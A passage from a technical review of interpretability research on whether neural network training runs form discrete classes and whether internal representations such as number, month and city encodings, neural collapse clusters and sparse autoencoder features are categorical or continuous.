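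This differs from their addition experiments, where the smallest models all scored near zero and a group of successful models appeared as size increased. In question formation, smaller models formed a single group with middling scores, and the scores of larger models were further apart. Some six-layer models scored far worse than a typical three-layer model because they applied the wrong rule more consistently.

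Zhao and colleagues suggest that the three-layer models lack the capacity to learn either rule. But 70% is well above the 25% expected from guessing and far from the linear rule's score, so the models have learned something. They might apply the hierarchical rule to 60% of the sentences and guess on the rest, which gives $0.6 \times 100 + 0.4 \times 25 = 70\%$. Or they might apply the hierarchical rule to 70% and the linear rule to the other 30%. Overall accuracy can't distinguish these cases, but accuracy on each sentence structure could.

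Changing the training mixture also split the runs into two groups. When 10% of the copied sentences were centre-embedded, some runs scored 0% and others between 80% and 100%. The runs that scored 0% followed the linear rule exactly, while many of the higher-scoring runs followed the hierarchical rule only most of the time. Even with only centre-embedded statements, some runs learned the linear rule. Zhao and colleagues think the data may not have been varied enough, which would fit the regimes Qin and colleagues found.

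### Wide variation without clear peaks

Runs with different seeds can also behave very differently without forming separate groups. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times, each time training the finished model further on the narrower task of deciding whether one sentence implies another. The runs started from the same BERT weights and differed only in data order and in the starting weights of a small added output layer.

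On ordinary test examples, all 100 runs scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. McCoy, Min and Linzen then tested them on sentence pairs designed so that a shortcut called lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. Under this shortcut, a sentence implies any other sentence made from its words, but "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On these pairs, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, with a mean of 28% and a standard deviation of 12 points.

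They report no test for separate peaks, but the runs did not simply split between the two extremes. If every run had scored either 5% or 55%, a mean of 28% would require a standard deviation of about 25 points. An even spread from 5% to 55% would give about 14. The observed standard deviation was 12 points, so many runs must have scored in between. The runs could still form two overlapping groups that are closer together.

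### Barriers between trained networks

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for groups in the weights of the same 100 models instead of in their scores. They took two models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, mixed the weights in different proportions, and measured the loss of each mixture on ordinary examples. The barrier between the models is the largest amount by which a mixture's loss exceeds the corresponding average of their own losses:

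$$B(\theta_1, \theta_2) = \max_{0 \le \alpha \le 1} \Big[ L\big(\alpha\theta_1 + (1-\alpha)\theta_2\big) - \alpha L(\theta_1) - (1-\alpha) L(\theta_2) \Big]$$

To form the groups, they used a stricter version that finds the largest barrier on any part of the straight path between two models. This gave groups of 88 and 12 models. Barriers were low within each group and tended to be high between the two.

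The groups also differed on the lexical-overlap pairs, which Juneja and colleagues had not used to form the groups. The larger group averaged 30.1% (standard deviation 11.0 points) and the smaller averaged 9.6% (standard deviation 3.3 points). This difference is better evidence of a real division than a gap in the test scores would be, because it links two separate measurements.

The two groups' scores still overlap. The best model in the smaller group scored about 16%, and if scores in the larger group follow a bell curve, eight or nine of its models should also score below that. Juneja and colleagues say in a footnote that the link between group and behaviour is continuous, because models in the larger group that lie close to the boundary behave a little more like those in the smaller one. Given this overlap, *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*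 (2023) goes too far in describing a division of the 100 models by lexical-overlap score as essentially equivalent to a division by connectivity.

Neither group follows the correct rule. Juneja and colleagues call the larger group "generalizing" because it does well on the test, but it averaged 30% on these pairs, where guessing would score 50%. They interpret the two groups as using different kinds of shortcut. The smaller group mostly treats a sentence as an unordered set of words. The larger group is sensitive to grammatical structure, but tends to assume that a sentence implies any clause it contains.

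On a second task, recognising whether two questions mean the same thing, the models again formed groups by connectivity. But the groups' average scores on the out-of-distribution test differed little (0.436 and 0.424 on a scale from 0 to 1). The groups were further apart, relative to their spread, on the ordinary test. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the out-of-distribution test may not capture the real difference between these groups. On this task there is good evidence of a division in the weights, but little evidence that it corresponds to two rules for handling word order.

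A barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. In the two-layer linear network with output $uv$ for an input of 1, the weights $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, -1)$ both give an output of 1. Halfway between them, the weights and the output are all zero. Larger networks have many such equivalent arrangements, because one can swap neurons without changing what the network computes. Juneja and colleagues tried to match up the neurons of different models and found them already aligned, so swapped neurons probably don't explain the barriers between those models.

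The barriers also apply only to straight paths. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between the groups along which the loss on ordinary examples hardly changed. So networks with intermediate weights and low loss exist, but possibly none of the 100 runs ended at one.

The same division doesn't appear in every model. RoBERTa has the same design as BERT but had more pretraining. When Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa models on the sentence-implication task, the models did better on the lexical-overlap pairs and didn't form clear groups, although the barriers were similar in size. Whether two classes appear can therefore depend on how the starting model was trained as well as on the task.

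### The same answers by different methods

Runs can also agree on every answer but compute them differently, and modular addition is the best-known case. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, like moving the hand of a clock. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong and colleagues, 2023) reported that similar networks often use another method, which the paper calls the pizza algorithm.

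*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) sets out this method step by step. For inputs $a$ and $b$, the network places each number on a circle at the angles $ka$ and $kb$, where $k$ is a whole number of full turns divided by the modulus. It then averages the two points. Their midpoint lies along the line at angle $k(a+b)/2$, so doubling that angle gives the angle of the sum. The score for a candidate answer $c$ is

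$$\left|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(k(a+b-c)\big)$$

added up over a few values of $k$. The clock's scores lack the factor in front. That factor is large when the two numbers are close together on the circle and zero when they are opposite, because the midpoint is then the centre and has no direction.

On a 12-hour clock face with one full turn, the factor is 0.87 for 8 + 6 but 0 for 8 + 2. Other numbers of turns don't help with 8 + 2, because odd numbers also give a factor of 0 and even numbers give 10 and 4 the same score. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, so the factor is never 0. If the modulus is 13, the factor for 8 + 2 is 0.12 with one full turn and 0.97 with two, and a network that uses both values of $k$ can get the answer. Both methods can therefore be right every time with an odd modulus, but under the pizza method the network's margin between right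 and wrong answers should vary with the distance between the inputs.

*The Clock and the Pizza* found sharp transitions between the clock and pizza methods as network width and attention strength varied. These are design choices, so the result doesn't show that networks of a single design, trained from different random seeds, fall into two classes. The paper also found networks that ran several imperfect copies of the pizza method in parallel, and some with more complicated solutions.

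It is easy to describe a continuum between the two methods. We could replace the pizza factor with

$$1 - \beta + \beta\left|\cos\frac{k(a-b)}{2}\right|$$

so that $\beta = 0$ gives the clock, $\beta = 1$ gives the pizza, and $\beta = 0.5$ is halfway between. If trained networks cluster near 0 and 1, the methods are separate classes in practice. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, "clock" and "pizza" are only names for the two ends.

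*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both networks carry out an approximate version of the same procedure, the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The theorem gives conditions under which a number's remainders identify it. For example, 8 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and 3 when divided by 5. Similarly, each group of neurons favours a set of roughly evenly spaced answers, and groups with different spacings together identify one answer. In one pizza network, a group favours answers about four apart.

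The two accounts are compatible because they describe the networks at different levels. The networks belong to one class in how they combine evenly spaced candidates, but to two classes in how they combine two inputs on a single circle. The finer, two-class description helps predict which input pairs have small margins, while the coarser one helps identify what the networks have in common. Anyone making a claim about mechanism classes should therefore specify the level.

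### Methods that assume discrete states

Some methods for studying training divide it into states by design. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, trained networks from many seeds and recorded quantities such as the size, mean and variance of the weights throughout training. They then fitted a hidden Markov model to the records. This model assumes that a run is in one of $K$ states at each checkpoint, and that its next state depends only on its present one. Each state produces measurements that vary around its own average. For a run with states $s_1, \dots, s_T$ and measurements $z_1, \dots, z_T$, the probability is

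$$P(s, z) = P(s_1) \prod_{t=2}^{T} P(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(z_t \mid s_t)$$

We observe only the measurements. The fitting procedure estimates the averages and the probabilities of moving between states that make the measurements most likely, then infers which state each checkpoint was in. This gives a map of the routes that runs take through training. Hu and colleagues used these maps to identify detours, which are states that some runs pass through and that slow their progress.

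Qin and colleagues cite this work as an earlier case of clusters in training dynamics. But the method can't establish that the states exist, because it assigns every checkpoint to a state regardless of the data. If a quantity rose in a straight line from 0 to 1 during training, a model with four states would divide the rise into four equal parts with averages of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. These four values would account for 94% of the variance, and the map would show three transitions even though the quantity rose steadily.

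Choosing the number of states by a statistical criterion doesn't solve the problem, because such criteria assume that there are states. They reward a closer fit and penalise extra states. As we added precise measurements of the straight line, they would select more and more states.

A fairer test would fit a second model whose hidden quantity varies continuously, and compare how well the two models predict runs that were not used to fit either. Researchers could also check whether the measurements cluster around each state's average, with few in between, as they should if the states are real. In the straight-line example, the measurements are spread evenly up to the boundary with the next state. The maps can still be a useful summary of training when there are no real states.

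### Three tests of a real class

Testing for item-by-item agreement, a barrier between groups, and persistence under longer training would give better evidence that a group of runs is a real class than the shape of a score distribution does.

Runs that share a rule should succeed and fail on the same items. If $p_o$ is the share of items on which two runs agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance from their scores, their agreement beyond chance is

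$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Two unrelated runs that each score 70% will both be right or both be wrong on 58% of items ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$). If they agree on 95%, Cohen's $\kappa$ is 0.88, and they probably have more in common than their overall score. Runs that all score 0% or all score 100% necessarily agree on which items are right, so researchers should compare their outputs instead. In question formation, for example, they should check whether the runs at 0% all move the first auxiliary.

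Agreement within a group also has to be higher than agreement between groups. On average, two of McCoy, Min and Linzen's fine-tuned models gave the same label to 93.1% of ordinary examples, even though the models differed greatly on the lexical-overlap pairs. High agreement on items that every model gets right, or that every model gets wrong, is not evidence for or against classes.

Barriers in weight space are most informative when the runs start from the same pretrained weights, as the BERT runs did. Networks trained from different random weights can all be separated by barriers, even those that follow the same rule. The question-formation models were trained from scratch, so researchers would first need to match equivalent neurons across networks, then show that barriers remain between the groups but not within them.

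If two groups are real end points, further training should not move runs between them. Juneja and colleagues compared their question-matching models at three stages of fine-tuning. Models near the centre of either group moved closer to that centre, while some near the boundary of the smaller group drifted towards the larger one. This suggests that the central models belong to stable classes and that some of the boundary models were still in transition. But fine-tuning lasted only three passes through the data, which may not be long enough for the central models to leave their groups.

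It is especially important to check whether runs that follow the linear rule keep following it. When Qin and colleagues trained on the original question-formation data, every run scored 0% on the out-of-distribution test by the time its training loss had levelled off, and only later did some begin to use the hierarchical rule. A study that stopped early would have found a single class. In a later study, Zhao and colleagues still found runs at 0% after 600,000 steps. Those runs might also switch with more training, though the number of steps makes this less likely.

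Both question-formation studies steadily reduced the learning rate, so by the end of a run the weights could hardly move and almost any behaviour could look settled. Training longer doesn't solve this if the learning rate keeps shrinking. A stronger test would restart the finished runs at a constant learning rate, with several data orders for each, and count how many move to a different group.

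## When an internal representation is categorical

A network can follow an exact rule and still represent its inputs continuously. The modular-addition network that Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered gives one definite answer to every sum, but it computes that answer by adding angles. We therefore can't tell from a run's outcome class whether its representations are categorical. To find out, we have to vary the input to one network at one checkpoint and see how the representation changes.

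Suppose we put each whole number from 4 to 20 into the same few sentences, such as "The recipe needs 12 eggs", and record a language model's activations at one layer. The activations could be arranged in at least four ways.

In a finite code, the activations take only a few distinct values, apart from small variations that don't affect the output. For example, the numbers 4 to 9 might all produce nearly the same activations, and the numbers 10 to 20 might share a different set. The activations for 9 and 10 would then be about as far apart as those for 4 and 20.

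With graded features, the network has a fixed, discrete list of properties, each with its own direction in activation space, but an input can have each property in continuously varying amounts. For example, the activations for 12 might combine a strong "two-digit number" feature, a moderate "age of a child" feature and a weak "time of day" feature.

In a stretched continuum, the numbers lie in order along a curve, but the step from 9 to 10 is longer than the difference in size predicts. In a plain continuum, the length of every step matches the difference in size. The curve may be a line or a circle, and with more than one quantity it becomes a surface.

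| Arrangement | The numbers 4 to 20 | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Finite code | Two tight clusters, 4–9 and 10–20 | Distances within a cluster are tiny compared with the gap, and changing them doesn't affect the output |
| Graded features | A different mixture of features for each number | Separate analyses, with other data or other seeds, recover the same features |
| Stretched continuum | A curve with an unusually long step from 9 to 10 | Pairs on either side of the boundary are farther apart than equally different pairs on one side |
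| Plain continuum | A curve with no unusual step | A smooth function of the number predicts the activations for numbers left out of the fit |

A categorical representation encodes inputs that vary by degrees as separate kinds, and only the finite code fully meets this definition. The arrangements can also occur together, for instance when one item on a list of features is itself a curve. Because whole numbers are separate inputs, there will be gaps between their activations in every case, so the question is whether the gap between 9 and 10 differs markedly from the others.

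### A line can be cut anywhere

The most common tool for studying representations is the probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations. Even if a probe for "10 or more" were right every time, this would not show that the network has a category for such numbers.

Suppose a network represents each number $n$ from 4 to 20 by a single activation equal to $\ln n$, which is a continuum. Since $\ln 9$ is 2.20 and $\ln 10$ is 2.30, a probe with a cut-off at 2.25 separates 4–9 from 10–20 without error. A cut-off at 2.60 separates 4–13 from 14–20 equally well.

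Real activations have many dimensions, which makes perfect accuracy even easier to reach. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (Cacioli, 2026) fitted a probe to the average activations for the numbers 4 to 20 in a Llama model with 8 billion weights. The probe perfectly separated numbers below 10 from the rest at every layer in the main analysis. But in a space of 16 or more dimensions, a flat boundary can generally divide 17 points into any two groups, so a probe could perfectly fit any of the $2^{17} = 131{,}072$ ways of labelling these numbers. In the same model, the distances between numbers given by a purely continuous description had a correlation of 0.92 with the measured distances.

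Testing the probe on numbers left out of the fit would address the excess of dimensions, but a threshold could still be placed anywhere along a line. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, call a feature presence-coding if a linear classifier can recover a yes-or-no property, and value-coding if a linear function can recover a quantity. The two definitions overlap, because anyone who can recover a number can also check whether it is at least 10. A successful classifier is therefore compatible with both.

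A probe for the quantity itself is more informative, as long as we know what score a finite code would get. If the numbers run from 4 to 20 and the activations encode only whether a number is below 10, the best guesses are 6.5 for the lower group and 15 for the upper one. Those guesses explain 69% of the variance, so a value probe that explains 70% is no evidence of a continuum. A probe that explains 98%, or that puts 4 to 9 in the right order, rules out a two-cluster code.

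Even a good value probe shows only that the information is present. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades evidence about features by the strength of the claim it supports, and places successful probes near the bottom. Claims near the top require researchers to change the feature and measure the effect on the network's behaviour.

### Clusters in the last layer

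The best-documented example of something close to a finite code comes from image classifiers. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training networks after the networks had stopped making errors on their training images, and measured the activations in the last layer before the output. They used three kinds of network and seven image datasets, each with the same number of images per class.

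As training continued, the activations for images of the same class converged on a single point. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the activations for the $i$-th image of class $c$, and $\mu_c$ their average. The within-class variation shrinks towards zero:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)(h_{i,c} - \mu_c)^\top \to 0$$

Meanwhile, the class averages moved as far apart as possible. Measured from their common centre, they approach equal lengths, and the cosine of the angle between any two approaches $-\frac{1}{C-1}$, where $C$ is the number of classes. Two classes end up at opposite points, three form an equilateral triangle, and ten are all about 96° apart. The average for cars is then as far from the average for trucks as from the average for dogs. The weights that produce the output line up with these averages, so the network in effect picks the class whose average is nearest. Papyan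 and colleagues call the whole pattern neural collapse.

If we trained a network only to label 4–9 "small" and 10–20 "large", full collapse would reduce the activations to two opposite points, one for each class, and they would no longer show that 9 is closer to 10 than to 4. However, the variation within a class becomes very small without disappearing, and it can still carry information. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten classes of a standard image dataset into five pairs and trained a network on the merged labels until it converged. The activations appeared to have collapsed into five clusters, but a clustering method that used no labels could recover the original ten classes from them.

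Whether a representation counts as a finite code depends on how the network uses the variation that remains within each class. If later computation ignores that variation, the code is finite in effect, even though a researcher can amplify the variation and extract information from it. One could test this by replacing each activation with its class average and checking whether the output changes.

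Collapse also concerns the end of the network, though *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) notes that earlier research found it more weakly in intermediate layers. How categorical a layer looks depends partly on what one measures. The paper also describes the activations with a "connectome" for each class, modelled on those used in brain imaging. Late in training, these connectomes became more variable within each class while the ordinary measure showed collapse.

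Papyan and colleagues made their measurements on training images, each of which belongs to one class, so they did not test gradual changes from one class to another. A network's activations change continuously with pixel brightness, so if we gradually morphed an image of a car into one of a truck, the activations would have to cross the gap between the clusters at some point. In a categorical representation, they would cross it during a small part of the morph.

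### Which kinds the network treats as similar

Language models represent similarities of meaning, which conflicts with what the theory of neural collapse predicts for them. A long passage of text almost never occurs twice, so each one usually appears in training with only one next token. The theory then predicts that passages with different next tokens end up equally far apart, however similar their meanings.

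*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) studied this with transformers trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input contained a variety of one of two colours, a variety of one of four shapes, and a number that made the input unique. The network had to output one of eight labels, such as "red circle". Nothing in the labels indicated that a red circle has more in common with a red square than with a blue star.

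They compared the similarities between activations with two templates. The attribute template gave 2 for inputs with the same label, 1 for inputs that shared only a colour or a shape, and 0 for the rest. The collapse template gave 1 for inputs with the same label and 0 for the rest. After 30 passes through the data, the largest network's activations closely matched the attribute template, and for some networks the correlation was close to 1. By 10,000 passes, the activations had moved towards the collapse template.

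The two templates correlate at 0.71 because both give their highest value to pairs of inputs with the same label. A completely collapsed network would therefore still score 0.71 on the attribute template. For this reason, it is important that the researchers repeated the comparison without same-label pairs and report that the early grouping by attribute remained.

Both arrangements consist of clusters, but they differ in whether the distances between clusters reflect what their members share. The experiment can't show how the network would represent a colour halfway between red and blue, because the varieties of each colour were separate tokens with no scale between them.

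The collapse was less complete in the two more complicated languages. In the language with uneven word frequencies, the final similarities still fluctuated between labels. In the one with nested grammar, traces of the grouping survived to the end of training, most clearly in networks with few dimensions. The grouping could also remain visible in earlier layers when the last layer had mostly lost it.

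A much simpler model without attention also grouped inputs by attribute, but this grouping later collapsed only if the model rescaled every activation vector to the same length. The end point therefore depends on the network's design as well as the labels.

These networks trained on the same inputs up to 10,000 times and predicted one token per input. Language models usually train on text they have not processed before and predict a token at every position, so the results don't show that their last layers come close to collapse. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave that case to future research.

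### The step from 9 to 10

The experiment with the numbers 4 to 20 provides evidence for a stretched continuum in language models. Cacioli borrowed the idea from research on human categorical perception. People can often tell two speech sounds apart more easily when a category boundary lies between them than when they differ by the same amount within a category. Psychologists first reported this in 1957 and, according to Cacioli, still argue about how to test for it and what causes it.

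The experiment used six models with between 3.8 and 9.2 billion weights, including the Llama model before and after training to follow instructions. For each number, Cacioli averaged the activations over four sentences, then measured the distance between every pair of numbers at each layer. Two templates competed to explain these distances. The continuous one uses only the difference in logarithms:

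$$d_{ij} = |\ln x_i - \ln x_j|$$

The boundary template adds 1 to this distance if one number is below 10 and the other isn't.

| Pair | Continuous template | Boundary template |
|---|---|---|
| 9 and 10 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 and 20 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 4 and 9 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 4 and 20 | 1.61 | 2.61 |

Cacioli scored each template by rank correlation, which compares only the order of the distances. Adding 1 to the distance between numbers on opposite sides of the boundary ranks all 66 of those pairs above the 70 that don't cross it, so 9 and 10 rank as farther apart than 4 and 9. The template therefore describes a very strong boundary, but it can score better even if the real boundary is weaker.

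In the main analysis, the boundary template did better at every layer of all six models. Cacioli repeated the test with numbers from 70 to 130, where the boundary is at 100, and with false boundaries at 15 and 150 as controls.

| Result across the six models | Boundary at 10 | Boundary at 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Best correlation, continuous template | 0.60 to 0.93 | 0.14 to 0.44 |
| Best correlation, boundary template | 0.70 to 0.96 | 0.32 to 0.68 |
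| Average gain from adding the boundary | 0.02 to 0.09 | 0.16 to 0.48 |
| Average gain at the false boundary | Below zero (15) | 0.01 to 0.04 (150) |

At 10, the continuous template fits well in most of the models, and adding the boundary improves the fit only slightly. At 100, adding the boundary helps much more, but neither template fits as well as at 10. The numbers from 70 to 130 cover a much narrower range of logarithms than those from 4 to 20, so size can account for less of the difference between their representations. Other properties, such as the first digit or whether a number is round, might account for some of what both templates miss.

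A more direct measure compares the length of the step from 9 to 10 with the average of the other steps between neighbouring numbers. Depending on the model, the step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as that average, whereas logarithmic spacing alone predicts a ratio of about 1.05. The step at the false boundary of 15 was 0.9 to 1.1 times as long as the others. In a two-cluster code, the other steps would be close to zero, so the ratio for the step from 9 to 10 would be very large. The numbers therefore lie along a continuum with one stretched step.

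The boundary may reflect how we write numbers more than their size. The number of digits changes at 10 and at 100, and so does the number of tokens in most of the models. The Llama models encode both 9 and 10 as single tokens and still show the effect, so the effect doesn't require a change in token count. Repeating the experiment with "nine" and "ten" spelled out would remove the change in digits but keep the difference in size.

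Cacioli's comparison with temperature also suggests that the written form matters. For temperatures from −20 to 100 °C, adding a boundary between "cold" and "hot" at about 22 °C worsened the fit in all six models. But "hot" is a vague category, as Cacioli acknowledges, and the minus signs and three-digit number in this series could have obscured a weak boundary. The result is evidence against a strong effect of the words "hot" and "cold", but it doesn't rule out categories with sharper limits.

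When prompted for the number of digits in a number, only two of the six models, Gemma and Qwen, placed a boundary at or near 10. The other four showed the stretched step in distance but could not classify the numbers by digit count. Research on people normally includes the ability to sort stimuli into categories in the definition of categorical perception. The analogy therefore holds for the distances in all six models, but for the full pattern in at most two.

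To test whether the Llama model uses the boundary, Cacioli took the direction the probe had learned for "10 or more" and added it to the activations while the model judged which of two numbers was larger. At layer 5, this changed the model's confidence by 0.62, compared with 0.01 for random directions of the same length. At layer 16, well inside the range where the boundary is clear, the change was only 0.02. The intervention therefore did not have its largest effect where the boundary is easiest to see.

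Random directions are a weak control, because the "10 or more" direction also points towards larger numbers. As a check on the direction, Cacioli reports an average correlation of 0.83 between the category and the main axis of variation in the activations. But any quantity that increases from 4 to 20 has a rank correlation of 0.83 with "10 or more", so a purely continuous representation would pass this check equally well. Adding a direction for "16 or more", where the number of digits doesn't change, would show whether the boundary at 10 is special.

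Cacioli registered the main hypotheses before collecting the data, which makes the comparison of templates more trustworthy. The study is a single-author preprint, and its intervention used only one model.

### Circles and maps

Months and days of the week repeat in a cycle, with January following December. According to Prieto and colleagues, Engels and colleagues found that the features for months and days in language models lie in ordered circles.

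On an evenly spaced circle, neighbouring months are 30° apart and have a cosine of 0.87, while opposite months, such as January and July, have a cosine of −1. In a fully collapsed code, every pair of months would have a cosine of −0.09. Both codes consist of 12 points, but only the circle preserves the order of the months.

A model could place 12 separate yes-or-no features around a circle, so order alone doesn't make the months a continuum. Prieto and colleagues recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each stretch of Wikipedia text, then trained a small network to compress each stretch's yes-or-no list into 1,000 numbers and reconstruct it. The network's directions for the 12 months formed a circle, even though each month was a separate yes-or-no feature in the lists.

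The circle came from the text, where January appears near February and December more often than near August. A standard statistical analysis of the word lists produces the same circle without any network. Giving overlapping directions to words that occur together lets the network use one word as evidence for another, such as "December" when it reconstructs "Christmas". When the researchers allowed more numbers for the compressed version, the months moved apart until their directions were at right angles, and the circle disappeared. Roman numerals kept their order for longer as the compressed version grew.

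In other tasks, the network needs the quantity itself. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one American city to another, such as north-west. A linear probe trained on some of the cities explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of the others. This accuracy on cities the probe had not been fitted to is good evidence of a continuous map. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so the map couldn't come from some cities appearing together more often than others.

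They also tested whether the network used the map. When they kept only the directions that carried the coordinates and replaced the rest of each city's representation with its average, accuracy fell from 98% to 93%. When they removed only the coordinates, it fell to 22%. In a similar test on a modular-addition network, with the sines and cosines of the angles in place of coordinates, accuracy fell from 100% to 94% when they kept only the sines and cosines, and to 3% when they removed them. These interventions are better evidence for a plain continuum than the shape of a plot is.

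The month circle in large language models could come from either source. We could test which by giving a model expressions such as "late March" and "the second week of April". If their activations fall in order along the arc between March and April, and moving an activation along the arc gradually shifts the model's answers about dates, the model has a continuous representation of the time of year. If each activation falls at the point for a month, the circle is an arrangement of 12 categories.

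### Looking for a fixed list of features

With numbers, months and cities, researchers know in advance which property to look for. To find features without choosing them first, they often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite each of the model's activation vectors as a sum of a few directions from a long list. Each item on the list, called a latent, has a direction and a rule for when and how strongly it is active.

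The method always returns a list of separate items, so its output isn't evidence that the model itself has one. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, set out what else should be true if it does. They start from the postulate that every activation vector has the form

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

$x$ is a text, and each column of $A$ is the direction of one feature. Each entry of $z(x)$ is the amount of one feature in the text. The entries are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero. There can be many more features than dimensions, so the directions overlap, but Peng and colleagues require them to be distinct enough that $z(x)$ can be recovered from $f(x)$.

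Their first theorem is that if such a list exists and the texts combine its features in enough ways, any other list that describes every activation exactly must either have more features in total or use more than $K$ of them at once for some texts. If it has fewer features in total, it must use at least $2K$ at once for some texts. For example, merging "tree" and "sidewalk" into one feature means using one feature instead of two when they occur together, but describing a tree by itself then takes an extra feature to cancel the sidewalk.

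The theorem requires features to combine in enough ways. For every set of $K$ features, their amounts must vary so much that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. If each feature were only on or off, each set would produce only one combination of amounts, and the condition would fail whenever more than one feature is active. The theorem therefore applies to a discrete list of graded features, not to a finite code.

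The theorem also doesn't show that real activations have this form. To get predictions, Peng and colleagues proved a second result about autoencoders with too few latents for the full list. Let $p_i$ be the share of texts in which feature $i$ is active, and let $T(m)$ be the sum of these shares for all features after the $m$ most common. If an autoencoder with $m$ latents comes close enough to the best possible reconstruction, it will recover every feature for which

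$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant. Larger autoencoders should therefore keep the common features that smaller ones found and add rarer ones. The proof doesn't give a usable value for $C$, so the theory predicts that many features will persist but not how many.

### How much of the list comes back

Peng and colleagues tested this using autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents. They used two embedding models, Google's gemini-embedding-2 and llama-embed-nemotron-8b, which each turn a whole text into a single vector. They matched latents one to one, counting a pair as a match if the cosine between their directions was at least 0.7.

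In the autoencoders with 4,096 latents, 73% of the directions for the Google model and 69% for the other model had a match in each of the five larger autoencoders. These matched directions, about 2,900 per model, equal roughly 2% of the number in the largest autoencoder, so the test provides little evidence about whether the remaining 98% are stable.

Autoencoders trained on different collections of text also shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, depending on the pair of collections. For directions found by principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features, the median match rate was 1% and the highest was 15%. So similarity between the collections doesn't fully explain the overlap.

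The theory also helps explain a common complaint about sparse autoencoders, that broad features split as the number of latents grows. With 512 latents, one latent responded to 96% of the test words beginning with "ab", 88% of those beginning with "ap" and 99% of those beginning with "as". With 2,048 latents, the nearest equivalent responded to only 24%, 34% and 39%, because narrower latents responded to many of these words instead. With 131,072, there was again a broad latent for "a", which responded to 95%, 93% and 98%. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller autoencoders use more latents per text, so the splitting probably resulted from too tight a limit on that number.

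### Features or tiles on a surface

A sparse autoencoder can also divide something continuous into separate latents. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points spread around a circle. With 4, 8 or 24 latents, each latent responded to its own arc, and together the arcs covered the circle. Adding latents kept reducing the autoencoder's loss slightly until there were dozens. Someone who saw only a list of the 24 latents might conclude that the data contained 24 separate features.

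Matching directions between autoencoders can't rule this out. Suppose one autoencoder covers the circle with 8 evenly spaced latents and another with 24. Each of the 8 directions has a counterpart among the 24 within 7.5°, a cosine similarity of at least 0.99. All 8 would count as persistent, even though the circle has no natural divisions.

Comparing when the latents are active is a better test. If each latent is on within its own arc and off elsewhere, the activity of a latent that covers 45° has a correlation of only 0.55 with that of a latent that covers 15° inside it. Peng and colleagues made this comparison too, again with a threshold of 0.7, and found that 60% of the features persisted for the Google model and 66% for the other. This is good evidence that most of these latents weren't tiles that kept dividing as the autoencoder grew.

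They could still be tiles that had stopped dividing. When Michaud, Gorton and McGrath used points that varied in distance from the centre as well as direction, the autoencoders did not tile the surface, and extra latents soon stopped helping. Whether an autoencoder tiles a continuous surface therefore depends on the surface's shape. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath leave open which kind of surface real language models contain.

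The answer also affects whether an autoencoder with many latents has found many features. In one of their simulations, the most common feature was a continuous surface and all the others were discrete. The surface took up most of the latents, and an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features.

Another test is to retrain the autoencoder on the same activations with a different seed. Because the language model stays the same, this measures the reliability of the autoencoder, not differences between training runs of the model. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated for each latent the probability that a similar one would appear in an independently trained autoencoder. Many latents did not reappear, but the unstable ones were concentrated in regions of activation space with relatively few dimensions, and those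 regions did reappear.

A tiled circle would give this result. Two autoencoders could each cover the circle with 8 latents, with one set offset from the other by half a tile. The activities of the closest latents would then have a correlation of only 0.43, even though both sets lie in the same plane. In that case the plane would be the real unit, and the choice of latents within it would be arbitrary.

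Gerasimov and colleagues show that separate features can produce the same pattern. In their artificial data, the real features shared a few dimensions, and the autoencoders recovered the shared region but not the individual features. So a latent's failure to reappear doesn't prove that the model has a continuum there. They also found that each unstable latent had little effect, so researchers may lose little by ignoring any one of them.

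The results on stability and instability can both be right. Peng and colleagues found that common features were more likely to persist than rare ones, so there may be a stable core of common features and many rare, unstable ones. However, they studied vectors for whole texts, and propose studying activations inside language models next. They also argue that discrete features can account for curved arrangements, and report that small sets of latents reproduce the arrangements for dates and colours. If so, "a list of features" and "a continuous surface" may sometimes describe the same activations.

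A latent's description in words is even weaker evidence than its stability. Shi and colleagues report that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. So being able to label a latent "small numbers" doesn't show that the model has a feature for small numbers.

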